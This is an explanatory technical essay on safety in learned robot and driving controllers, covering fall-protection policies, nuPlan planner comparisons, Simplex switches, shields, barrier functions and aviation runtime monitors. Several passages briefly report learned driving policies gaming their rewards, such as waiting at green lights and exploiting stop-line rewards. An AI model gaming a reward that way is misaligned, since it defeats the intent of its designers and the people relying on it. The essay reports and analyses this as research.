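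China already has a humanoid standard, which requires a robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation to default to a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Freezing is reasonable for a robot standing on two feet with working motors. A robot in mid-stride would first have to step to the capture point, and a robot whose motors have failed cannot freeze.

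### Learning to fall

Since no balance controller works every time, some researchers train robots to fall with less damage. *SafeFall* (2025) uses two learned networks. The first, a small recurrent network that keeps a memory of recent readings, monitors the robot's movements and predicts whether a fall has become unavoidable. When it signals a fall, the second network, inactive until then, takes over the motors to spread the impact over time and over sturdy parts of the body.

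The developers trained the second network by reinforcement learning, with a reward that takes into account which components are fragile. They tested it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid of about 35 kilograms. The robot fell forwards off a step, backwards and sideways, and the developers also used a rope to make it fall while it ran at 3 metres a second. It fared considerably better than in unprotected falls.

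In the pendulum example, the ankles lose control after 0.56 seconds and the robot hits the floor after 1.7 seconds, which leaves about 1.1 seconds for a protective movement. If the predictor signals the handover only once a fall is certain, it uses up that time, but signaling too early makes the robot fall when a step could have kept it upright.

Copying how people fall is only partly useful for robots. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a falling person protects the head first and may injure an arm doing so, but the arm heals. A robot's metal parts absorb impact poorly and don't heal, and a broken wrist can put the robot out of service. The developers therefore let simulated robots try many ways of falling and rewarded those that did the least damage.

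*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) adds soft protectors to the robot's body. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable way of falling, but when trained to imitate example movements, the robot learned to turn so that its padded areas landed first. It came through repeated trials without structural damage. The researchers expect to need larger and more varied sets of examples before this works across many kinds of falls. They also cut the power while the robot was dancing. Without power, the motors can't carry out a learned fall, so only the padding protects the robot.

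These methods are designed to protect the robot, and a robot that falls without damaging its wrists may still land on a bystander. Digit 5 is taller than a G1 and weighs nearly four times as much, so its fall releases roughly five times the energy. To protect people too, developers could add a heavy penalty for falling towards someone. The robot would then need to track where everyone is standing while it falls, which again depends on the person detector.

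## Rule-based and learned driving planners on the same test

Digit needs a trained network to recognise people, because rules for that are very hard to write. But once other software has located the road users around a car, engineers can either write or train the planner, the program that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared both kinds on the same test. Their hand-written planner drove far better than the learned ones, although the learned ones were much better at predicting what a human driver would do.

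### The nuPlan test

The test was nuPlan, which *NuPlan* (2021) proposed as the first benchmark for learned planners. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues recorded 1,282 hours of human driving for it in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). Each scenario lasts 15 seconds and begins in a recorded traffic situation. The planner receives a map, a route and the positions of nearby objects over the past 2 seconds, and outputs a path for the next 8 seconds.

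In an open-loop test, the car repeats what the human driver did, whatever the planner outputs, and the test only measures how far the planned path is from the human's. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's path, so a planner that drifts towards the kerb has to continue from there. The surrounding traffic either replays its recorded movements or reacts to the car. When it reacts, the other vehicles follow a simple formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), while pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording.

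Dauner and colleagues give the closed-loop score in their *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023):

$$\text{score} = \prod_{m} s_m \times \frac{\sum_w k_w s_w}{\sum_w k_w}$$

The factors $s_m$ cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the road, driving against the traffic and making too little progress. A car that hits a pedestrian or a moving vehicle scores zero for the scenario. The terms $s_w$ cover time to collision (weight $k_w = 5$), progress (5), speeding (4) and comfort (2). A car that breaks no rule but covers only 90 per cent of the human's distance scores $(5 + 4.5 + 4 + 2)/16$, or 97 out of 100.

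A car that covers less than 20 per cent of the human's distance also scores zero. A planner that stops for good whenever it has no clear path therefore gets the same score as one that runs somebody over. But being hit from behind by another vehicle does not count against the car, so a brief needless stop reduces only its progress and perhaps comfort scores.

### Fifteen candidate plans

The hand-written planner, PDM-Closed, repeats these steps throughout the drive:

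1. It searches the map for the shortest sequence of lanes along the route and takes the centre line of those lanes.
2. It predicts where other road users will go by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction. It treats a red light as a stationary obstacle.
3. It generates 15 candidates by combining three paths (the centre line and a line 1 metre to either side) with five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit.
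4. It simulates each candidate for 4 seconds, with a copy of the benchmark's own model of the car.
5. It scores the results for collisions, leaving the road, driving against the traffic, time to collision, progress and comfort.
6. It outputs the candidate with the highest score. If even this one leads to a collision within 2 seconds, an emergency brake can replace it.

Within each candidate, IDM sets the acceleration:

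$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{10} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + v h + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to whatever is ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap closes. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$ of 1 metre, the distance the car covers in $h = 1.5$ seconds, and an allowance for closing speed. The maximum acceleration $a$ is 1.5 metres per second squared, and the target braking rate $b$ is 3. For a car approaching a red light at 10 metres a second, $s^*$ is $1 + 15 + 23.6$ metres, so the car starts to brake about 40 metres before the light.

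In 2018, Uber's self-driving software predicted an object's path from its label. PDM-Closed uses a single assumption to predict the paths of all moving objects, so a wrong label would not change its prediction.

According to Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, its emergency brake works only when the car is travelling below 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour). It then slows the car at only 4.05 metres per second squared, nuPlan's limit for comfortable braking. At higher speeds, the car follows its best candidate even if the simulation predicts a collision.

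### What the planners scored in 2023

Dauner and colleagues ran the planners on 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, a selection known as Val14.

| Planner | Kind | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDM on the centre line | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
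| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human driver | | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, even though it has no information about other road users. Its inputs are the centre line and the car's own movement over the past 2 seconds. In an open-loop test, when the human driver brakes for a pedestrian, the slowdown appears in the planner's next input, and the planner only has to continue it to score well. In a closed-loop test, no human brakes first, so PDM-Open doesn't slow down for the pedestrian.

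PDM-Closed has the opposite problem because it obeys the speed limit, while the drivers in the recordings often sped. The open-loop test counts a plan as a miss if it is more than 8 metres from the human's path within 5 seconds, and a scenario scores zero if over 30 per cent of its plans miss. If the human drives 2 metres per second over the limit, a plan that keeps to the limit is 10 metres behind after 5 seconds and counts as a miss.

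PDM-Hybrid does well on both tests because its network corrects only the part of the plan beyond the first 2 seconds. The planner makes a new plan long before the car reaches that part, so the correction improves the prediction but has almost no effect on the driving. An early version of this planner won the 2023 nuPlan competition. The entries ranked second to fourth each combined a network with an optimiser, a collision check or a game-theoretic method.

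PDM-Closed also benefited somewhat from its similarity to the test. It ranks its candidates with a close copy of the benchmark's score, and in reactive traffic the other cars follow the same formula, IDM, as its candidates. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that this second similarity may give IDM planners an unfair advantage. The copied score probably matters less, since *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports that a textbook planner with its own scoring reached 90.0 in replayed traffic, only 2.8 points below PDM-Closed.

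PDM-Closed's score of 92 in reactive traffic, compared with 80 for the recorded human, does not show that it drives better than a person. The human's car replays a fixed path while the traffic around it behaves differently than it did in the recording, so the car hits vehicles that the real driver would have avoided.

### Why copying errors grow

Urban Driver and the other learned planners here used imitation learning. A network that copies a human driver almost perfectly can still drive badly, because each error changes the situation it has to respond to next. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the human ever drove. The training data contains no example of how to get back from there, so the network is more likely to make another error, which may take the car even further from the human's path.

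Suppose a drive has $T$ steps, and on the situations in the human's drives the network picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$. Each wrong action costs 1. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, though, the first error puts the car in unfamiliar situations for good, and every later action is wrong too. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, and it then costs at most $T - t + 1$. Adding up all the steps gives

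$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\epsilon$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that the extra cost of plain imitation is at most $T^2\epsilon$. They note that on some tasks the cost does grow with the square of $T$.

In their remedy, DAgger, the network drives and an expert supplies the right action for every situation the network gets into. The network then trains again on the old and new examples together. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$, plus a constant that does not grow with $T$. The error rate $\epsilon$ now refers to situations the network itself gets into, so the network has to be able to copy the expert there as well. The factor $u$ is the most that a single wrong action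 can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small if the expert can recover quickly. If one wrong action puts the car in a ditch, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

A drive of 100 seconds with ten decisions a second has $T = 1{,}000$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $u = 1$, the limits are

$$T^2\epsilon = 100 \qquad \text{and} \qquad uT\epsilon = 0.1$$

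The first figure is a worst case, and most imitation planners do much better. But doubling the length of a drive quadruples the first figure and only doubles the second.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares camera-driven networks on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in reconstructed street scenes. A network trained with corrective data scored 14.6 points higher than one that only copied. When the vehicle ahead stopped in one scene, the network with corrective data slowed down and steered around it. The copying network failed because its training examples contained too few of the situations that come before such a stop.

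### Learned planners since 2025

Several planners now match or beat PDM-Closed in closed-loop driving, but many of them still use hand-written rules to rank or correct a network's output. For example, FlowDrive, a network trained on human driving, scores 85.37 alone in reactive traffic. It scores 92.96 when it is guided towards more varied manoeuvres and PDM-Closed's scoring is used to choose among the resulting paths. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves such combinations out of its comparison because their scores don't show how good the network is.

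Reinforcement learning avoids the copying problem because the policy trains on the consequences of its own driving. *CarPlanner* (2025) reports a planner trained this way that beat PDM-Closed by 4.02 points in replayed traffic, on a different set of nuPlan scenarios. The planner scored slightly below PDM-Closed in reactive traffic, which its training had not included.

The difficulty moves to the reward. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found that a widely used reward sometimes taught a car to wait at green lights. The reward paid the car for standing still at a red light, and the lights in that simulator were mostly red, so waiting for the next red phase earned more than driving on. They replaced it with

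$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - C$$

where $RC_t$ is the share of the route completed in that step, the factors $p_{i,t}$ reduce the reward for minor violations such as speeding, and $C$ is a penalty for a collision or running a red light. A major violation also ends the drive. Since a route can be completed only once, waiting earns nothing. In their main experiments, the resulting planner scored 91.3 in replayed and 90.6 in reactive traffic, just below PDM-Closed. The appendix reports 93.87 and 93.12, which is above it in both.

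*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive many of the cars in the simulated traffic. The planner scored 94.19 in reactive traffic, slightly ahead of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play planner that scored 93.8. It learned without human demonstrations, and no hand-written planner checks or replaces its output while it drives. Training did use hand-written rules, both to penalize violations and to control many of the other road users.

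### Rare situations

Val14 consists mostly of ordinary driving. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced InterPlan, which modifies nuPlan scenarios to make them unusual. According to *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), InterPlan adds road users or obstacles, changes the car's destination and alters how other drivers behave. Its 80 scenarios include jaywalkers, construction zones and crashed cars.

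| Planner | Hand-written parts in use while driving | Val14, reactive | InterPlan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | All | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 candidates | All | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates | All | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| FlowDrive | None | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive with rules | Guidance and scoring | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed, scoring and collision check | 94.18 | 54.10 |
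| TerraZero | None | 94.19 | 70.87 |

PDM-Closed and FlowDrive with rules both score zero in the ten InterPlan scenarios with crashed cars. PDM-Closed considers only paths within 1 metre of the lane centre, so if a wreck fills the lane, the planner can only stop behind it, much as Brooks's robot stopped in front of its wall. Mosaic, which runs both planners and picks the better plan at each step, scores 29.80.

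PDM-Closed's weakness in rare situations comes partly from its own set of rules. SPDM, a variant of PDM-Closed, gains more than 21 points on InterPlan when it considers 60 candidates instead of 15. Its Val14 score drops by only 0.7 points, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a trade-off of tuning rules for rare cases. *RAD-LAD* (2026) also argues that results on tests of rare situations partly reflect PDM-Closed's design, and presents another rule-based planner that does significantly better.

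TerraZero leads the best SPDM by about 7 points. Each of the 80 scenarios is worth at most 1.25 points, so six scenarios could account for the lead. TerraZero also trained many times on scenes with jaywalkers, construction cones and clusters of crashed cars, which are rare in recordings of human driving. Its high score is good evidence that training on such scenes works, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in situations that nobody thought to simulate.

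The choice of simulated traffic can reverse the ranking of planners. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM vehicles around the car with learned ones that behave more like human drivers. On a set of difficult scenarios called Test14-hard, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner without rule-based correction, rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, by 90.6 to 88.5. Test14-hard is also harsh on PDM-Closed because its makers picked scenarios on which that planner performs poorly. Traffic that imitates recorded drivers may also favour planners trained on such recordings, just as IDM traffic favours planners that use IDM.

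### What a simulator cannot show

nuPlan gives the planner nearly perfect information. Its makers computed each object's position after the drive, using later sensor readings as well as earlier ones, and they excluded heavy rain and night. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested Urban Driver with small random errors in the objects' positions and sizes, and its score fell only from 67 to 64. Errors of this kind would not reproduce the repeated changes of label in the Uber crash. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) uses a self-play planner with the same scores as TerraZero's only as a teacher for a camera-driven network, since the planner itself needs exact positions and a detailed map.

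Simulated road users are also more predictable, or more cooperative, than real ones. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the developers hope to use them on real streets. The policies ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Expecting other drivers to give way may work well when they are all copies of the same policy, but human drivers in Tartu may not give way.

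A driving planner's score can improve while its ride becomes less comfortable for passengers. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares the planner Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning. The planner's score in reactive traffic rose from 81.0 to 87.7, but its peak jerk also rose.

The scores at the top of the table are no longer very informative about safety. Le Large and colleagues examined all 16 collisions that the simulator attributed to Mosaic. No planner could have avoided ten of them, for instance because the scenario began an instant before impact or an object appeared from a faulty recording. In two more, the other vehicle was at fault. TerraZero's collision score implies at least 11 collisions on the same scenarios, and some of these may have the same causes.

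Val14 contains less than five hours of driving. A planner that has no collisions on the test could still be far more dangerous than human drivers, who average millions of miles between fatal crashes. Each scenario also ends after 15 seconds, so if the car stops in the middle of a junction near the end, the simulation is over before a queue forms behind it or an ambulance needs to get past.

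## A simple checked controller behind a learned one

Simulated tests cannot rule out rare fatal errors in a learned planner, but engineers don't have to prove the planner safe if another part of the system can always recover from its mistakes. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unproven controller normally runs the system, and a switch hands control to a simple, proven controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the system safe.

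Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and gaining the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. This original purpose did not involve neural networks.

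### Checking the result

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove that it works. They may also have a much faster program that they cannot verify. They let this program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and a small checker then goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is correct however badly the fast program performs.

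This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. A steering command often has no such test, since nobody can tell at the time whether it is the right one. Sha proposes checking only the state the command would lead to. The switch accepts the command if the simple controller could recover from that state, and rejects it otherwise. The states from which the simple controller can recover form the recoverable set. Within that set, the switch does not intervene, even if the learned controller takes a pointless detour or gives the passengers an unpleasant ride.

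Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and was new with that aircraft. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

The engineers still have to verify the simple controller and the switch. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt either, that both run on time, and that the simple controller works despite every fault the design allows for.

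### The recoverable set of a braking robot

Suppose a robot is driving towards a stationary obstacle, and its simple controller can only brake. At speed $v$, with a delay $t_d$ before the brakes act and a deceleration $a$, the robot needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 10 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance $d_{\text{stop}}$ is $2 + 10 = 12$ metres. The recoverable set contains every pair of speed and gap where the gap is at least $d_{\text{stop}}$, so at this speed the switch must act before the gap falls below 12 metres.

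| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed on a dry floor | Distance needed on a wet floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.5 m | 6 m |
| 10 | 12 m | 22 m |
| 15 | 25.5 m | 48 m |

The switch also has to account for how far the robot will travel before the next check. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot covers a metre between checks. At a gap of 12.5 metres the robot could still stop in time, but by the next check the gap would be 11.5 metres, which is too short. The switch therefore has to hand over at 13 metres, or at about 13.5 if the learned controller is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared.

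In the wet-floor column, the brakes slow the robot at only 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 22 metres to stop from 10 metres a second. If nobody has updated the model, the switch still waits until the obstacle is just over 12 metres away. After the delay, 10 metres remain, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 7 metres a second. The simple controller has braked as its designers intended and their proof is correct, but the proof holds only for a dry floor.

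The switch should also avoid returning control to the learned controller too soon. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a switch that returns control once the system is safe and stable. If the braking robot returned control as soon as it was back inside the recoverable set, the learned controller could immediately speed up again, and control would flip back and forth several times a second. Engineers can prevent this chattering by requiring a wider margin for returning control than for taking it away.

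### Shields

A shield blocks individual actions that could break a formal rule and lets the learned policy choose among the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) writes the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "this must never happen" or "this must not happen until that has happened." A program computes the shield from these rules and a simplified model of the robot's surroundings.

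Suppose the hospital delivery robot must never stand still in the opening of a fire door, and that it can only drive forward or wait. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The program marks every situation that breaks the rule, which here means standing still in the doorway.
2. It marks every situation in which all the available actions could lead to a marked one. If the robot is in the doorway and a person is standing just beyond it, driving on would hit the person and waiting would break the rule, so the program marks this situation too.
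3. It repeats the second step until it finds nothing more to mark.
4. When the robot is running, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked situation.

The robot may therefore enter the doorway only if nobody could step into the space beyond before it gets through. An engineer writing a rule table by hand would have to think of this case, but the program derives it from the rule. The result also allows the robot to wait in the corridor but not in the doorway.

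The shield does not depend on how the policy works inside. In every experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most experiments they learned better. The main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

If the surroundings are partly random, it may be impossible to guarantee that the robot follows the rule, so the shield can use a risk threshold instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simulated walk along a slippery cliff above lava. Before training starts, software computes once the lowest achievable probability of ending up in the lava. A low threshold can still allow a lot of risk over many steps. If the shield permits steps that each have a 1 per cent chance of a fatal slip, a policy that takes 50 of them has a 39 per cent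 chance of ending up in the lava.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function changes an action only as much as safety requires. Engineers define a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, for example the distance between a robot's gripper and a mug. They then require

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the gripper is to the mug, the more slowly it may approach. At every step, a small optimisation finds the permitted action nearest to the one the policy chose:

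$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second, a gripper 10 centimetres from the mug may approach at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and at 5 centimetres the limit is 0.1. The distance can shrink but never reaches zero. If the gripper is 10 centimetres away and the policy commands 0.3 metres a second towards the mug and 0.1 sideways, a Simplex switch would replace the whole command. The filter only reduces the approach speed to 0.2 and keeps the sideways movement, so the arm may still move past the mug and finish its task.

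In all these designs the simpler part can overrule the more capable one, whereas in Brooks's subsumption architecture higher layers overrode simpler ones. A lower layer in Brooks's robot regained control when the higher one stopped sending messages, but a Simplex switch can take over while the learned controller is still sending commands.

### Monitors for a taxiing aircraft

Aviation has gone furthest in turning the idea into a standard. F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM, describes how a monitor and a recovery function can keep a complex function within safe bounds. ASTM (2021) expects the standard to provide a way to accept aircraft functions that are difficult to certify by traditional methods. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that, for every condition in which the complex function operates, engineers need a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and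 a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or rule out operation in that condition. Both must also meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed.

Cofer (2020), in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration with an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) explains that current methods cannot verify or certify such a network. The team at Collins Aerospace therefore left it unproven and added four monitors:

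| Monitor | Method | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPS | Adds up velocity readings to track the distance from the centreline | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns | If GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration readings | If both of the above are missing |
| Confidence | Compares the camera image with the network's training data | To help return to normal after an intervention |

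A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it stopped, and commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that they are correct.

The order of preference makes sense because small errors add up. After a minute, a constant error of 0.05 metres per second in the GPS velocity puts the position estimate off by 3 metres, while a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the acceleration reading puts it off by 18 metres. The inertial monitor can therefore bridge only short gaps, and it starts from the best recent estimate from the other two.

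These monitors can locate the aircraft, but they don't make the network unnecessary, because a monitor can be much less accurate than a controller. Suppose an aircraft can be 15 metres off the centreline before a wheel leaves the runway. A monitor with an error of up to 3 metres has to intervene when its estimate reaches 12. That error is too large for good steering but small enough to keep the aircraft on the runway. If the error grows to 10 metres, the monitor has to intervene at 5, so it will intervene unnecessarily more often.

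Needless halts matter here because other aircraft use the runway. Cofer lists minimising them among the safety requirements, along with staying on the runway. The slow command is a compromise that shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' results to become more certain.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained the network poorly. One version was trained only on morning images and then steered the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. The monitors detected the resulting errors and kept the aircraft safe by slowing or halting it. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes this as a simulated defect. The videos and slides demonstrate that the parts work together against a fault the team chose, but they don't report how often the monitors missed errors or halted the aircraft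 needlessly.

Other researchers have examined networks for the same job directly. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) described runway scenarios in a programming language, used them to search for failures of Boeing's system, and retrained its network. Retraining can make interventions rarer, but a search that finds no more failures does not prove that there are none.

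Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. This is easier for taxiing, because the distance from a line is a single number that GPS can measure without a camera. Agility's Digit 5 would need a check on whether a network has missed a crouching person, and engineers have no equally simple way to do that.

In flight, the recovery function has to be another manoeuvre instead of a halt. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a version for avoiding other aircraft. A neural planner and a conventional backup planner each propose a route, and a selector predicts whether each one would keep enough distance from the other aircraft. A mathematical analysis of Boeing's avoidance network had found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The selector does not depend on finding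 such flaws in advance, because it checks each proposed route. Cofer still expected vision networks to remain a challenge wherever aviation demands the highest level of assurance.

### Filters for learned robot arms

The vision-language-action models that control robot arms usually have no explicit rule against hitting things. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier function to one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and the image to name the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras supply its position. The software encloses the object and the gripper in separate ellipsoids, and the barrier function corrects the model's actions to keep the two apart. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time π0.5 needs.

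They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a simulated set of 16 tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path, in 1,600 runs. π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1 per cent of the runs on its own and in 68.9 per cent with the filter. The share of completed tasks rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then hid the target, but on the longest tasks it fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

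Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, provided that the software identifies the right object and the ellipsoids enclose both the object and the gripper. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to failures of these conditions, which occurred when the vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the software discarded too many depth readings at the object's edges. The proof covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow could still hit something.

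Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended the protection to the whole arm and any object it holds. Their software divides the space around the arm into small cells and marks the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation, which also describes the shape of a stretched membrane under a load, to get a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle and positive in between. This serves as $h$ for hundreds of points on the arm and the held object. They retested the earlier filter alongside their own, with a revised method of counting collisions and with the correct obstacle given to the earlier filter:

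| Controller | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| With the VLSA filter | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| With the VLPSA filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The new filter cut the collision rate to a third of the earlier filter's, but the arm did not complete more tasks safely, because in many runs it avoided the collision and then failed the task. When the researchers left the held object out of the calculation, the share of runs without a collision dropped to 76.7 per cent, which shows how much the filter depends on having the arm's current shape.

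They also ran the filter on a real arm that had learned to put a banana in a bowl from 430 demonstrations without obstacles. A person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the arm completed the task twice without a collision. The filter had to update quickly. With 1-centimetre cells throughout the workspace, each update took about 260 milliseconds, in which a hand moving at 1.6 metres a second travels 42 centimetres. Using fine cells only around the task and coarse ones elsewhere cut the update time to 8.5 milliseconds. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a correct safety decision can be useless if it arrives too late.

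Correcting the motion while the model is still generating it may hurt performance less. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) does this and reports 82.81 per cent collision avoidance and 81.62 per cent task success on SafeLIBERO. These figures predate Wilkinson and colleagues' revised test, so comparing them directly with the table would be unreliable.

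Distance is not always the right measure of danger. A robot pulling a block out of a tower has to touch the tower, and the danger is that the tower falls. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore uses a filter learned from data. A network called a world model predicts what will happen after each action, and a second calculation uses these predictions to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a failure. If the estimate shows that the robot would soon be unable to avoid one, a learned fallback policy takes over.

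A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. In one test, a model that had never encountered a car entering a forbidden area predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Seo and colleagues therefore trained several networks to make the same prediction, and their filter treats an action as a failure when the networks disagree strongly. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull out the middle block of three, the policy failed in 41 per cent without a filter, 30 per cent with a filter that lacked the disagreement measure, and 20 per cent with the full filter. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1 to 8 per cent, so part of the gain came from unfinished tasks.

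This design gives up the feature Sha's argument depends on, because the monitor and the fallback are now also learned. Seo and colleagues do not claim that it prevents every failure. The statistical method they use to set the disagreement threshold limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but it does not limit how often the filter misses a dangerous unfamiliar one.

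### What the guarantee depends on

A Simplex guarantee holds only if the switch receives the robot's true state, the model used to compute the recoverable set is correct, and the fallback ends in a safe state.

If a sensor in the braking example reads 14 metres when the gap is 11, the switch leaves the learned controller in charge although it is already too late to stop. Engineers can subtract the sensor's largest error from every reading, but that does not help with an obstacle that is missing from the readings. A switch also does not help if it gets its information from the software it is supposed to guard against. In the Cruise crash, the tracking software placed the woman beside the car, and a perfect switch that used the same position would have allowed the car to move. The taxiing monitors avoided this by using GPS and inertial sensors as well as the camera. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026)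 applies the architecture to perception and favours combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor, because duplicates of one learned component can share the same fault.

The wet floor makes the model inaccurate. An engineer could assume a wet floor all the time, but a robot with 12 metres of clear space would then have to stay below about 7.3 metres a second even when the floor was dry. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes constructing the safe region while the system is running, so that it fits the current conditions. The robot would then have to detect the water before it needed to brake.

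The model must also include what other people may do. If somebody steps out 8 metres ahead of a robot travelling at 10 metres a second, the robot immediately leaves the recoverable set, whatever the learned controller commanded. To stop for a person who might appear 3.5 metres ahead, it would have to pass every blind corner at no more than 5 metres a second. Designers who find this too slow have to accept some collisions that the fallback cannot prevent, and they should state that exception in their guarantee.

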